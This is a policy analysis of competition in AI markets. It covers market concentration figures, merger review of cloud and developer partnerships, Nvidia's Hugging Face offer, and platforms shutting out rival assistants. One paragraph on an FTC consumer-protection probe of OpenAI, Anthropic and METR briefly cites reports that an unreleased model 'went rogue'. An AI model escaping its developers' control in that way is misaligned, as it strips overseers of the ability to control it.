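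The ranking changes again when suppliers are measured by spending. In December 2025 the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures estimated that Anthropic received 40% of what businesses spent on model APIs, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. Those three shares alone produce an HHI of 2,770. Menlo is a major investor in Anthropic, so it benefits from a report that puts Anthropic first. The estimate is also old for this market, because Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was nearly four times its revenue for all of 2025.

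Consumer use looks the most concentrated. Similarweb, which sells web-traffic data, estimated in January 2026 that ChatGPT received about 65% of visits to the main chatbot websites, down from about 87% a year earlier, and Gemini about 21%, up from about 6%. These figures omit mobile apps and assistants built into other products, so they probably understate Google's position in particular.

| What it counts | Date | Largest supplier's share | HHI | Who produced it |
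|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activity on OpenRouter | Mid-2026 | 19% | About 1,150 | Akimitsu, an academic |
| Paid use of models | Early 2026 | 34% | 2,086 | Du, an academic |
| Business spending on APIs | Late 2025 | 40% | At least 2,770 | Menlo Ventures, an Anthropic investor |
| Visits to chatbot websites | January 2026 | About 65% | At least 4,600 | Similarweb, a seller of traffic data |

Only OpenRouter's figure is below the US threshold of 1,800, and it covers the customers who can switch most easily. The table suggests that supply is highly concentrated for consumers and probably for businesses too, but less so than in 2023. The estimates are too rough to support a merger case. Company announcements don't help much either. In October 2025, OpenAI reported 800 million weekly ChatGPT users, and Google reported 650 million monthly Gemini users. Someone who opens an app once a month is included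 in Google's total but in only one of OpenAI's four weekly counts, and someone who uses both apps is counted twice.

*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (November 2026) finds concentration rising even as the number of firms grows. It counts relationships between firms, such as supply deals, rather than sales. Its result is compatible with falling shares for the leading models, because the largest companies can sign deals faster than other firms while losing some customers to new developers.

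### Shares further up the chain

Akimitsu's main finding is that concentration rises towards the physical inputs. On the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, cloud computing scores only 1,410, below the US threshold for a highly concentrated market. High-bandwidth memory scores 4,174, and the advanced packaging that joins memory to AI chips scores 8,100. The machines that print the most advanced chips score 10,000, the maximum, because a single company makes them.

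The cloud figure conflicts with the OECD's, which gives the three largest providers 74% of the world market in 2023. Even if those three had equal shares, the market would score at least 1,825 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. The two sources must be using different market boundaries or dates, and the difference decides whether the market counts as highly concentrated. Neither figure isolates the AI chips that model developers rent, which matter more to them than ordinary web hosting.

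Compute can also be used to compare developers, since those with the most capacity can run the most experiments and serve the most customers. But share of compute is not a substitute for share of sales, because a more efficient developer may serve twice as many customers with the same chips.

### How far ahead are the leaders?

A rival with few customers can still discipline the leader if its model is nearly as good. Capability indices measure how close it is, and they are harder for a developer to flatter when an independent group runs them. Leaderboards based on people's votes turn the results into ratings, where a lead of d points means that voters should prefer the higher-rated model's answer with probability

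1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)).

A rating lead of 35 points, roughly the gap between first and second place that Korinek and Vipra reported in November 2024, gives an expected win rate of 55% in head-to-head comparisons. A lead of 100 points gives 64%. A 55-to-45 edge in quality cannot by itself explain why one chatbot receives three times as many visits as the next, so habit, brand and default placement probably matter a great deal in consumer chat.

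A gap can also be measured in time. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models lag by four months on average, but that average can hide the uses where a lead matters most. The lag is longer in cyber capabilities, and a bank that needs to find flaws in its software before attackers do can't wait half a year for a cheaper model.

Public indices also omit models that a developer offers only to chosen partners. The OECD warns that such selective access could favour large incumbents in cloud computing, cybersecurity and finance. If the practice spreads, the indices may show a small gap among models that anyone can buy, even as those models fall further behind the ones that excluded firms cannot get.

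### Are five frontier developers enough?

In March 2026 Ryan Baasch, deputy director of the White House's National Economic Council, told an antitrust event that "concentration does not seem to be a problem here right now". According to Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026), he counted "at least five frontier AI labs", said one overtook another on some benchmark every week, and urged antitrust enforcers to be wary of intervening. Baasch advises the president on economic policy and doesn't run an antitrust agency, so his remarks are a political view rather than a finding.

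Under the government's guidelines, a market with five suppliers is highly concentrated. The guidelines use concentration to identify risky mergers, not to diagnose a lack of competition, so this doesn't refute Baasch. The economists Akimitsu reviews add that a high HHI can simply mean that efficient firms have won customers. A market with two firms selling similar products can be more competitive than one with ten firms that collude. There is little evidence of weak competition at the frontier. Leaders lose their place within months, new developers keep entering, and customers get better models for the same price.

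The OECD accepts most of this evidence. It calls the market for models "highly oligopolistic" but says the leading firms face strong pressure from new models. It worries that this pressure may not last, because a few companies control the inputs every challenger depends on. The five largest US technology firms invested $400 billion in 2025, and forecasts put their 2026 spending at $660 billion. An incumbent with that much capacity can survive a year with the second-best model, which a start-up might not.

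Akimitsu agrees that the inputs are the problem but doubts that competition authorities can do much about the most concentrated ones, such as chip packaging and refined minerals, which foreign firms or states control. Akimitsu also argues that the main danger with these inputs is losing supply rather than paying more, since each is a small part of the final product's cost. That argument is weaker for compute, on which Anthropic spends more than half its revenue. Authorities also have more power over compute, because the largest cloud providers are American companies that do business under US, EU and UK law.

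Baasch's assessment fits business sales through APIs better than consumer chat, where the leader gets about two-thirds of visits. The figures on inputs are good reason to expect concentration among models, but they do not show that it has happened yet. If it does happen, the number of developers on the OECD's frontier should fall, leading models should keep their rank for longer, and prices for the newest models should rise relative to the cost of running them. The OECD already collects data that would show the first two changes. Measuring the third requires data on developers' costs and contract discounts, which are mostly confidential.

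## What can authorities find out, and which deals can they review?

Authorities can often compel firms to disclose confidential costs and discounts. Merger law gives them another way to learn about the market and a chance to block harmful deals, but it has not covered several of the most important AI deals.

### Six sources of information

If an authority suspects that a cloud provider puts a developer it has invested in ahead of other customers when supplying chips, the authority could look for evidence in six places.

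| Source | Legal basis | Usual speed | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public data | None needed | Days | Contracts and negotiated prices stay hidden |
| Voluntary replies | General research powers, such as section 5 of the UK's Enterprise Act | Weeks to months | Firms choose what to disclose |
| Market studies | Enterprise Act; EU Regulation 1/2003; FTC Act, section 6(b) | One to two years | The market may change before the study ends |
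| Compulsory orders | FTC Act, section 6(b); US civil investigative demands; EU Regulation 1/2003 | Months | Authorities must keep most answers confidential |
| Merger filings | US Hart-Scott-Rodino Act; EU Merger Regulation; Enterprise Act | One to two months for a first decision | They cover only deals that qualify |
| Case discovery | Court rules | Years | It covers only the issues in dispute |

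Public data would confirm that chips were scarce but would not show who got them first. In July 2024, for example, Microsoft told investors that it was "constrained on AI capacity". Voluntary interviews could add detail, but a start-up may be afraid to complain about a provider it depends on.

Authorities can use a compulsory order to obtain a provider's internal records. The FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) quotes one provider's complaint that "scarce GPU resources are being disproportionately used by a few large customers". (GPUs are the most common AI chips.) A provider also wrote in 2023 that it could not serve a growing number of start-ups that needed chips for short periods. These documents show that large customers got better terms during a shortage, but not that a provider withheld chips to weaken a rival.

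US agencies generally need approval from the White House budget office before they send the same questions to ten or more firms. The FTC therefore usually limits a study to nine firms or fewer when it needs to move quickly.

Merger filings contain internal papers in which executives assess their competitors, often written before anyone expected an authority to read them. Discovery can reveal more, because each side in a lawsuit can demand emails and question witnesses under oath. In its case against Meta, the FTC relied on a 2008 email in which Mark Zuckerberg wrote that "it is better to buy than compete". The FTC still lost at trial, nearly five years after it sued. If a judge dismisses a claim early, as happened with the ChatGPT subscribers' antitrust claim against Microsoft, it may never reach discovery.

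Authorities' investigations can be just as slow. French officials carried out their raid in the graphics-card sector in September 2023. Nvidia sold several generations of chips in the nearly three years before *France's antitrust probe into Nvidia is nearing its end, regulator says* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the case was almost complete.

### What the CMA learned by asking

The CMA launched its review of foundation models in May 2023 under its general research power, so firms did not have to answer its questions. Using this power helped it publish a first report in about four months, in September 2023. It published an update in April 2024.

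The CMA counted more than 120 new foundation models in the roughly six months after its first report, for a total of over 330. It also found more than 90 partnerships and investments involving the same six companies: Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia. The number of models can therefore grow quickly while many of their developers come to depend on a few partners. But the number of deals does not measure influence, because a multibillion-dollar investment and an agreement to list a model in a cloud marketplace each count as one.

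The CMA named three risks: restricted access to inputs, powerful firms steering customers towards particular models, and partnerships that reinforce existing market power. The four authorities' joint statement echoed these that July. The CMA called the risks "interlinked", and one deal can create all three. Suppose a cloud provider invests in a developer, which agrees to train its models on the provider's chips. The provider then builds those models into its office software, where millions of people use them. If it also gets exclusive access to the best model, its software improves, attracts more users and produces more data for training. A rival developer would have to match the chips, software and data to compete.

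The CMA said it would worry more about a partnership if one side had power over an important input, the models were highly capable, one side had power in a market where firms use the models, or one side gained influence over the other's work. In 2024 Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI had all four features. The CMA was already examining that partnership and said it would step up its use of merger control. It also warned that some partnerships would fall outside the merger rules, and that firms may have designed some of them that way.

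The CMA could not use the review to change any contract. The review gave it an overview of the market and a list of deals to examine more closely, but the CMA needed to see private agreements to learn whether the risks were real.

### What the FTC learned by compelling answers

In January 2024 the FTC sent compulsory orders to Microsoft, Amazon, Google's parent company Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic. It demanded their agreements, information about the agreements' practical effects, any analysis of their effect on competition, information about AI inputs, and anything the companies had told other governments. The companies replied through September 2024, and the FTC published its staff's findings in January 2025.

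The press had already reported the main sums:

| | Microsoft and OpenAI | Amazon and Anthropic | Google and Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | $13.75 billion | $8 billion | $2.55 billion |
| Developer's commitment to spend on the investor's cloud | "Billions" | At least $4 billion | At least $3 billion |

FTC staff used the term "circular spending" for deals in which much of a cloud provider's investment in a developer returns to the provider as cloud revenue. Suppose a provider invests $4 billion in a developer, which promises to spend $4 billion on the provider's cloud. If supplying that service costs the provider $2.4 billion, the provider gets a $4 billion stake for a net outlay of $2.4 billion. An investor without a cloud would have to pay the full $4 billion. However, the advantage disappears when chips are scarce, because the provider could have sold the same capacity to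 someone else for $4 billion.

At least one provider had said publicly that it negotiated its investment and the cloud commitment separately. But the internal documents suggested that several of the companies saw the two as linked, and one listed a large cloud commitment first among its reasons for the partnership. Authorities are unlikely to get evidence like this without a compulsory order.

Staff found that the cloud firms' control rights varied. At least one partnership let a cloud firm's executives advise the developer, and at least one gave the cloud firm advance notice of important decisions. Microsoft also had a non-voting observer on OpenAI's board until July 2024. Some of the companies had discussed the possibility of a cloud firm buying its partner outright.

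Several partnerships restricted what the developer could offer to other cloud providers. In at least one case, the developer had to keep the models on its investor's cloud as up to date as those on its own API. It could not launch a new model on its own service first or attract direct customers with substantially better models. This requirement protects the cloud service's customers from getting an inferior version, but it also limits competition between the developer and its investor for the same customers.

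The cloud firms received a lot of sensitive information. At least one saw weekly revenue trends and customer numbers from its partner's API, and one contract required the developer to share financial data. Another document described a partnership as a "multi-year crystal ball into the future needs of AI infrastructure". At least one cloud firm planned to use its partner's outputs to train its own models. All three cloud firms develop models that may compete with their partners', so they could use this information to decide which products to copy and what to charge for them.

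The developers benefited too. They received chips at discounts sometimes much larger than publicly listed ones, along with technical support and access to the cloud firms' business customers. At least one company thought that only a few developers could keep improving on the best models, and that those developers would need partnerships to get enough compute. Without these deals, OpenAI and Anthropic might have challenged the large technology firms later or not at all.

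Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, supported publishing the study but objected to its discussion of possible harms. Joined by Commissioner Melissa Holyoak, he argued that a quick study of three partnerships could not support broad conclusions, and he advised readers to skip that discussion or treat it with "tremendous skepticism". He became FTC chair three days later.

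Ferguson was right that the study could not establish harm to competition. The FTC sent no orders to rival developers or cloud providers, and its staff acknowledged they would need evidence from others in the market. But his objection does not apply to the contract terms, which staff read in the companies' own documents. A more serious problem for outsiders is that the published version hides which company agreed to which term. The findings are also out of date in places. For example, Microsoft has since given up its exclusive rights to supply OpenAI's compute and sell its models.

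### Studies since 2025

In July 2025, the CMA finished a much deeper investigation of cloud services, which took 21 months and used compulsory powers. The investigation found that competition was not working well and recommended that the CMA consider giving Amazon and Microsoft strategic market status, which would allow it to write rules for each company.

Japan's Fair Trade Commission published a report on generative AI in June 2025. It covered restricted access to inputs, firms that favour their own products, and partnerships that large firms use to obtain skilled staff. India's competition authority published a study that October, which encouraged companies to audit their own AI systems for competition problems.

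Digital Policy Alert's *Fair Trade Commission published report and policy statement on generative AI* (2026) records another study, issued on 18 March 2026 after a consultation between July and September 2025. Taiwan's Fair Trade Commission most likely wrote it, since the dates don't match those of the reports from its Japanese and South Korean namesakes. The commission published a policy statement with its report. Such statements help companies by explaining how an authority expects to apply existing law, whereas a study may only describe the market.

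### When does a minority stake count as a merger?

UK merger law can apply when one firm gains "material influence" over another's policy, even without buying it outright. A stake of as little as 15% may be enough. A later move from influence to control counts as a new merger. But the CMA normally has only four months to act after a deal is completed and becomes public.

That time limit mattered when the CMA examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI. It asked for comments in December 2023 and decided in March 2025 that it could not review the partnership. In the CMA's view, Microsoft had gained material influence in 2019, too long ago to review, and had not gained control since. The CMA noted that OpenAI had recently become less dependent on Microsoft for compute. It also stressed that its decision did not clear the partnership of competition concerns.

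The European Commission reached a similar conclusion in 2024, finding that Microsoft had not gained lasting control of OpenAI. EU merger law does not cover influence short of control, so a large investor can shape a developer's plans without triggering a review.

The CMA could not review Amazon's investment in Anthropic because the deal met neither of the UK's tests, which do not depend on the amount invested. In September 2024 it found that Anthropic's UK turnover did not exceed £70 million, the threshold at the time, and that the two companies did not together supply 25% of any relevant UK market.

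Parliament has since changed the law so that, from January 2025, the CMA can also review a deal if one firm has at least a third of a UK market and UK turnover above £350 million, and the other has some connection to the UK. Amazon might meet that test because of its position in cloud services. The CMA would still have to show that Amazon had gained material influence, and it could not show this for Google's stake in Anthropic.

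In the US, companies generally don't have to report large purchases of non-voting shares in advance. Amazon and Google reportedly hold such shares in Anthropic. The ban on anticompetitive acquisitions can still apply to these deals, but officials have to find them on their own.

### Hiring the staff instead of buying the company

A large firm can also hire a start-up's best people and license its technology without buying the company. FTC staff describe three such deals from 2024. Microsoft hired Inflection's chief executive to run its consumer AI business, Amazon hired Adept's chief executive to run one of its AI units, and Google rehired a founder of Character.ai to help lead work on Gemini.

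The CMA decided in September 2024 that the Inflection deal was a merger, since Microsoft had acquired the team and know-how that made Inflection a business. It cleared the deal because Inflection had been a weak competitor. The European Commission also thought the deal qualified as a merger, but had no power to review it after seven countries withdrew their requests for a review.

These deals can be good for start-ups that would otherwise fail, and their investors get some money back. They are worrying when the start-up was a serious rival, partly because they are hard to undo, since even a court that can order a company to sell a subsidiary cannot order researchers to return to their old employer.

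Large technology firms also made many ordinary acquisitions without reporting them. An earlier FTC study, cited in the 2025 staff report, found 616 such deals by Google, Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Microsoft between 2010 and 2019. About two-thirds were worth between $1 million and $25 million. More than three-quarters included non-compete agreements for founders and key employees. Most small acquisitions are probably harmless, but no authority could check them in advance.

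### Small turnover, large importance: Run:ai

Turnover is a poor guide to a young company's importance. In April 2024, for example, Nvidia announced that it would buy Run:ai, an Israeli maker of software that shares AI chips among tasks, for a reported $700 million, but Run:ai's sales were too small to require an EU filing.

Italian law lets the country's competition authority call in some deals below its usual thresholds. The authority called in Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, then asked the European Commission to take over the review under Article 22 of the EU Merger Regulation. The Commission accepted the case and approved the purchase without conditions in December 2024. It thought Nvidia was probably dominant in data-centre GPUs but found that customers had other software to choose from.

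Nvidia sued anyway, because the outcome affects its future deals. In September 2024 the EU's highest court had ruled, in a case about the genetics company Illumina, that the Commission cannot review a deal at the request of a country that has no power to review it itself. Italy did have that power, but Nvidia argues that the Commission still should not have accepted the case, because companies cannot plan a deal if a country may decide afterwards to call it in. Supporters of the Italian law reply that fixed thresholds allow dominant firms to buy promising rivals before those rivals have much revenue.

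The EU's General Court is due to rule in Nvidia's case on 16 December 2026. If Nvidia wins, the Commission may lose its main way of reviewing small AI deals, and national authorities would have to handle them one by one. If Nvidia loses, more countries will have a reason to adopt laws like Italy's.

An authority with jurisdiction over a deal cannot always block it, although EU courts have recently made blocking deals easier. *Keeping a market where it is can now be the harm* (Schrepel, 2026) analyses a General Court ruling of 9 September on Booking's attempt to buy the flight agency eTraveli. Booking had 60–70% of the market for hotel bookings through online travel agencies. The court held that adding even a few tenths of a percentage point to that share could harm competition if it helped Booking keep its position. The same reasoning could apply when a dominant chip designer buys a company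 in a neighbouring market, but Schrepel notes that the ruling is narrow and open to appeal.

### Nvidia and Hugging Face

Nvidia offered $12.93 billion for Hugging Face on 3 September 2026, including $11.9 billion for shareholders and up to $1 billion to keep staff, according to 方 (2026), in *輝達百億美元併購Hugging Face 美國司法部審查影響AI競爭*. The offer is around 86 times Hugging Face's annual revenue of about $150 million. The site hosts more than 3 million models and serves over 18 million developers, which helps to explain the price.

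That revenue is too low for the EU's main merger test. Germany and Austria also have tests based on a deal's price, and Hugging Face's price is far above both thresholds. If Hugging Face does enough business in either country, that country could review the purchase or ask the Commission to do so. In the US, reporting depends mainly on the deal's value, so Hugging Face's low revenue doesn't matter.

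Citing two unnamed people, Reuters reported on 28 October that the Justice Department was looking into Nvidia's $12.9 billion Hugging Face deal. Officials wanted to know whether Nvidia would gain control of a key distribution point for AI, according to *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026). CNBC separately confirmed the inquiry but not the questions officials had asked, according to EconoTimes' *Reuters Says DOJ Asks How Nvidia-Hugging Face Deal Could Affect AI Rivals* (2026).

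The questions are part of a wider investigation that began under President Biden. In *报道：美国司法部质询英伟达收购Hugging Face一事*, 鲍 lists the other subjects, including Nvidia's purchases of Run:ai and SchedMD, which makes software for scheduling work on supercomputers. Officials have also looked at a deal in which Nvidia licensed technology from the chip start-up Groq and hired its engineers. They reportedly asked whether Nvidia had offered customers more chips if they also bought its networking equipment and Groq's processors.

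The usual concentration test would not flag Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face. Nvidia mainly sells chips and Hugging Face mainly distributes models, so the deal would barely change the HHI in either market. The concern is foreclosure, because Nvidia could make models easier to run on its own chips than on AMD's, or give its own models more prominence. It could also learn which models were gaining users before its competitors did, much as the cloud firms in the FTC's study learned from their partners' data.

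Nvidia has promised to support other companies' chips and clouds and to keep Hugging Face open-source. It presents the purchase as a way to strengthen open models against closed systems such as OpenAI's. That claim is plausible because Nvidia sells more chips when more companies can run their own models. Developers could also move their files to another host if the site became less useful.

The promises may still leave room for harm, because Nvidia could support AMD's chips but release improvements for its own chips months earlier. Voluntary promises are also hard to enforce, whereas a formal settlement could set deadlines, require equal access and appoint someone to check compliance. Authorities could record how well popular models on the site currently run on each company's chips, as a baseline for later comparison.

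Nvidia expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027. By 29 October, eight weeks after the announcement, there was no public sign of a "second request", the demand for more documents that begins an in-depth US review. Companies and officials often keep such requests private, so outsiders can infer little from this about the likely result.

### Learning about safety through consumer protection

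In September 2026 an FTC official confirmed that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reported that the investigation had begun earlier in the year, before an unreleased OpenAI model went rogue, and that the FTC expected to demand information within weeks. *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (Ruberry, 2026) called the investigation the first major US regulatory action since reports of models going rogue.

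The FTC is treating this as consumer protection rather than antitrust. US law bans deceptive practices, such as a misleading claim about a product's safety. It also bans unfair practices, which cause substantial harm that consumers cannot reasonably avoid, unless benefits to consumers or competition outweigh the harm. The FTC can prove either without defining a market or showing that a company has market power.

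The FTC could ask for evidence that an antitrust inquiry might never cover, such as incident records, safety test results, and what developers knew when they described their models as safe. METR, a non-profit that tests models, could show whether its findings matched what developers told the public. The FTC has limited power to bring cases against non-profits, so METR may be more useful to it as a witness than as a target. But developers may share less with outside testers if they expect the government to see the results.

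The FTC has used compulsory orders for a similar purpose before. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.ai, to explain how they tested companion chatbots and limited harm to children. Such orders can reveal a company's safety practices, but they do not let the FTC approve or ban a frontier model before its release.

### What should an authority watch?

An authority can follow most of the market without a new investigation by using the public figures in the table below. These are easy to check often, and officials could treat a sudden change as a sign that they should use their compulsory powers. The thresholds are suggestions for when to start asking questions, not legal tests or proof of harm.

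| Indicator | Source | How often | Change that should prompt action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers on the OECD's price and quality frontier | OECD data | Quarterly | Fewer than five, down from eight, for a year |
| Lag between the best closed and open-weight models | Epoch AI estimates | Quarterly | More than nine months, up from about four |
| Five largest owners' share of AI compute | Epoch AI estimates, checked against company records | Twice a year | Above 80%, up from 71% |
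| Largest developer's share of spending, for businesses and consumers separately | Compulsory orders to developers and cloud marketplaces | Yearly | Above 40% and still rising after two years |
| Flagship prices compared with running costs | List prices and confidential cost data | Yearly | A wider gap with no clear gain in quality |
| Customers who change their main supplier | Billing records and surveys | Yearly | A fall after prices rise or service gets worse |
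| Waiting times for chips | Compulsory orders to cloud providers | Yearly, or after complaints | Partners get similar orders much sooner than other developers |
| Exclusivity, parity and spending commitments | Contracts between developers and investors | Yearly, and after each major deal | A developer must buy most of its compute from an investor that sells rival models |
| Minority stakes and deals to hire staff and license technology | Press reports and compulsory orders | Quarterly | A leading firm takes most of a rival's technical team |
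| Safety claims compared with internal test results | Consumer-protection demands | After a serious incident | A developer's public claims contradict its own tests |

Section 6(b) already allows the FTC to collect some of this regularly. It covers "annual" as well as "special" reports, so the FTC could ask the same few firms for the same figures each year. This would take up the firms' time and give officials more secrets to protect. But the yearly figures would show whether waiting times and contract terms were getting better or worse, which a single study cannot do.

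## Can the owners of phones, search engines, messaging apps and clouds shut rival models out?

A developer with enough chips and an excellent model can still fail to reach customers, because many people use whichever assistant comes with their phone, search engine or office software. The firms that own those products often have their own models. Some have closed particular channels to rivals, most clearly on WhatsApp, but no case has yet shown that this drove a major developer out of the market.

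A platform owner can make its model the default, the one that opens unless the user changes a setting, or pre-install it beside other choices. It can tie the model to another product, so that customers who want one must take both. It can rank its own app above rivals', a form of self-preferencing, or ban rivals. A cloud provider can offer discounts to customers who use its model.

### How much lost distribution is too much?

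Losing distribution threatens a rival's survival when it leaves the rival with too few customers to cover its fixed costs. In the earlier entry model with five firms, a developer had to sell 1 billion units to break even. If customers buy 5 billion units in total and a quarter of them would freely choose the rival, the rival sells 1.25 billion units and can lose up to a fifth of those sales and still break even.

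More generally, the rival covers its costs if

s(1 − kd)Q ≥ F/(p − c).

Here Q is total use, s is the share the rival would win if users chose freely, k is the share of use that passes through the owner's channel, and d is the fraction of the rival's sales in that channel that it loses. F is the fixed cost, p is the price and c is the cost per unit. The percentages below are invented to show how the test works.

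| Conduct | What an authority would measure | k | d | Rival's sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | People who would prefer the rival but keep the default | 50% | 60% | 0.88 billion |
| Pre-installation only | People who would prefer the rival but never install it | 50% | 20% | 1.13 billion |
| Lower app-store ranking | Downloads lost when the app moves down the list | 50% | 10% | 1.19 billion |
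| Ban from a messaging app | Users who do not follow the rival to its own app | 30% | 80% | 0.95 billion |

Only the default and the ban push this rival below 1 billion. The result depends heavily on d, which is hard to observe. Evidence at the US trial over Google's search monopoly showed that Bing handled about 80% of searches on Microsoft's Edge browser, where it is the default, but only about 6% of searches overall. The gap is partly because people who dislike Bing also tend to avoid Edge.

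In a field experiment by the economist Hunt Allcott and colleagues, requiring Google users to choose a search engine raised Bing's share by only about one percentage point. But when the researchers paid people to use Bing for two weeks, about a third preferred to keep it. Defaults therefore seem to work largely by stopping people from learning about the alternative, so they should be weaker for AI assistants as long as people keep trying several.

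Bundles and discounts need a price test. If an office suite costs $30 a month alone and $36 with an assistant, the assistant's effective price is $6. A rival that spends $8 a month to serve each user cannot match that price without losing money, even if it is just as efficient as the suite's owner.

A cloud discount can have the same effect. A bank might spend $9 million on cloud services and $1 million on models, and get 5% off everything if it uses the cloud owner's model. A rival would have to charge $500,000 for the model work to match the discounted total of $9.5 million. If the work costs $600,000 to run, the rival loses money.

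In practice, cloud discounts usually reward a customer's total committed spending rather than use of one model. *Decoding Competition Concerns in Generative AI* (Tyagi, 2025) lists these discounts among the reasons cloud markets are concentrated. A provider that also earns money from rivals' models, as Amazon does from Claude, has less reason to steer customers away from them. The paper also cites a complaint from Google that Microsoft tied its Azure cloud to Windows Server. Google withdrew the complaint in November 2025, after the European Commission opened its own cloud inquiries.

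Courts can find that a firm broke the law without proof that a rival fell below break-even. US courts have often looked for exclusive terms covering roughly 40–50% of a market, while the EU test is whether a dominant firm's conduct is capable of excluding competitors.

### Google's search defaults

In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained its search monopoly through exclusive contracts with Apple, Samsung, browser makers and others. Google paid more than $26 billion for default placement in 2021, and the contracts covered about half of US searches. The government argued that the defaults brought Google queries, the queries improved its results and advertising, and the revenue paid for more defaults.

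The remedies in the Google search case also cover generative AI. In September 2025 Judge Mehta barred Google from exclusive distribution deals for Search, Chrome, Google Assistant and the Gemini app. He also ordered it to share some search data with qualified competitors, which can include AI companies. He later limited default contracts to one year.

AI also made Mehta more cautious. He refused to make Google sell Chrome or stop paying for default placement, partly because AI developers had the money and technology to challenge the company. He also feared that banning the payments would hurt phone and browser makers that rely on the income.

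Allowing payments still favours the firm that earns most from each user. If Google makes $40 a year from a default user and a newcomer makes $10, Google can outbid the newcomer every year, even when the newcomer's product is just as good. The ban on exclusivity lets a phone maker promote the newcomer as well, but there is still only one default.

Both sides have appealed. MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026) reports that government lawyers want the appeals court to uphold the monopoly finding but reverse the decision to let Google keep sharing search revenue with Apple and others. Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default* quotes the states' warning that Google will otherwise be "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct".

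Google replies that it won customers with a better product. MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026) quotes its argument that "Competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws." Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that the two sides asked for an appeal hearing as early as 9 December 2026. They are still arguing in the trial court about how to carry out the existing order. Google says the government's proposals go beyond what Mehta intended, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*.

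Vaheesan (2026) argues in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper* that the penalties do not match the offences. In September 2026 another judge declined to break up Google's advertising-technology business, which a court had also found to be an illegal monopoly. Vaheesan works at the Open Markets Institute, which filed briefs supporting the government in both cases. The criticism is fair on defaults, because Google keeps the revenue advantage that lets it outbid others. It is weaker for AI, because ChatGPT became the most-visited chatbot without buying the default position on any major phone or browser.

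### Publishers' content

Google's search engine also gives it bargaining power over websites. The European Commission is investigating whether Google uses publishers' work in its AI search features without paying them fairly or giving them a real chance to refuse. The investigation also covers Google's access to YouTube content.

A publisher can tell Google not to use its pages to train Gemini, but that setting does not keep the pages out of the AI summaries above Google's search results. Blocking Google's search crawler would keep them out, but it would also remove them from search. If a newspaper gets 40% of its visits from Google and the summaries take away a quarter of those, it loses 10% of its visits by staying and 40% by leaving, so it will stay. A rival developer without a search engine has no search traffic to withhold, so it may have to pay for the same articles or do without them.

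This could be an abuse if Google is using its power in search to get an input that rivals must buy. Google answered that the complaint behind the case risked stifling innovation in a highly competitive market. It can also argue that summaries are part of a modern search engine, just as short extracts have been for decades. Opening an investigation does not establish an infringement, and the Commission has no deadline for finishing this one.

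The foreclosure claim needs more evidence than the fairness claim. Publishers may deserve payment even if rivals can build good models without their articles. To show foreclosure, the Commission would need to find that rivals give noticeably worse answers or face much higher costs because they lack Google's access.

### Rival assistants on WhatsApp

Meta pre-installed its assistant, Meta AI, in WhatsApp in March 2025. Other assistants could still reach users through the WhatsApp for Business API, which companies use to message their customers. ChatGPT, Perplexity and smaller services such as Luzia and Poke did so.

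On 15 October 2025 Meta banned general-purpose assistants from that interface, immediately for newcomers and from 15 January 2026 for existing services. The ban covered firms whose AI was the "primary (rather than incidental or ancillary) functionality", as quoted by Italy's competition authority, the AGCM. A travel agency could keep a bot that answered questions about bookings, but OpenAI could not offer ChatGPT.

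Italy's competition authority, AGCM, acted first, opening an investigation in July 2025 into whether Meta was "imposing" its assistant on WhatsApp users, a tying theory (*The Italian Competition Authority launches investigation into Meta*). It added Meta's ban on rival chatbots to the case in November and ordered Meta to suspend the ban in December. Meta called that order "fundamentally flawed" and said chatbots strained systems not designed for them, according to Reuters' *Italy watchdog orders Meta to halt WhatsApp terms barring rival AI chatbots* (2025). Italy closed its case in June 2026 because the European Commission had extended its own investigation to Italy, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Meta*.

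In March 2026 Meta let rivals back onto WhatsApp for a fee. The Commission decided that the fee was high enough to have the same effect as the ban. If the fee were 5 cents a reply, for example, a user who received ten replies a day would cost the developer $15 a month, and most people use assistants for free. Meta then offered one month of free access, according to Morningstar's *Meta Gets EU Antitrust Order to Open WhatsApp to Rival AI Chatbots*.

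On 9 June the Commission ordered Meta to restore free access to WhatsApp on the old terms while the investigation continues. It provisionally found that Meta dominates consumer messaging in Europe, that Meta withdrew access to infrastructure it had opened to others, and that waiting could cause irreparable harm (European Commission, 2026, *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp*). Ribera (2026), in *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures*, said the market could otherwise have tipped before the case ended. The order lasts until June 2029 at the latest and is the Commission's first use of interim measures since 2019.

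The legal dispute is partly about whether rivals need WhatsApp. Steptoe's *Must Meta Open WhatsApp to Competing AI Assistants* explains that a dominant firm must normally grant new access only if competitors cannot do without it, whereas withdrawing existing access is easier to condemn. The law firm still expects the final decision to depend on whether access is indispensable. The legal blogger escadas disagrees in *The Italian Competition Authority Imposes Interim Measures*, citing the EU court's *Android Auto* judgment. Under that ruling, a firm that built a platform for outside firms to use may have to grant access even if access is merely useful. The WhatsApp interface fits that description well.

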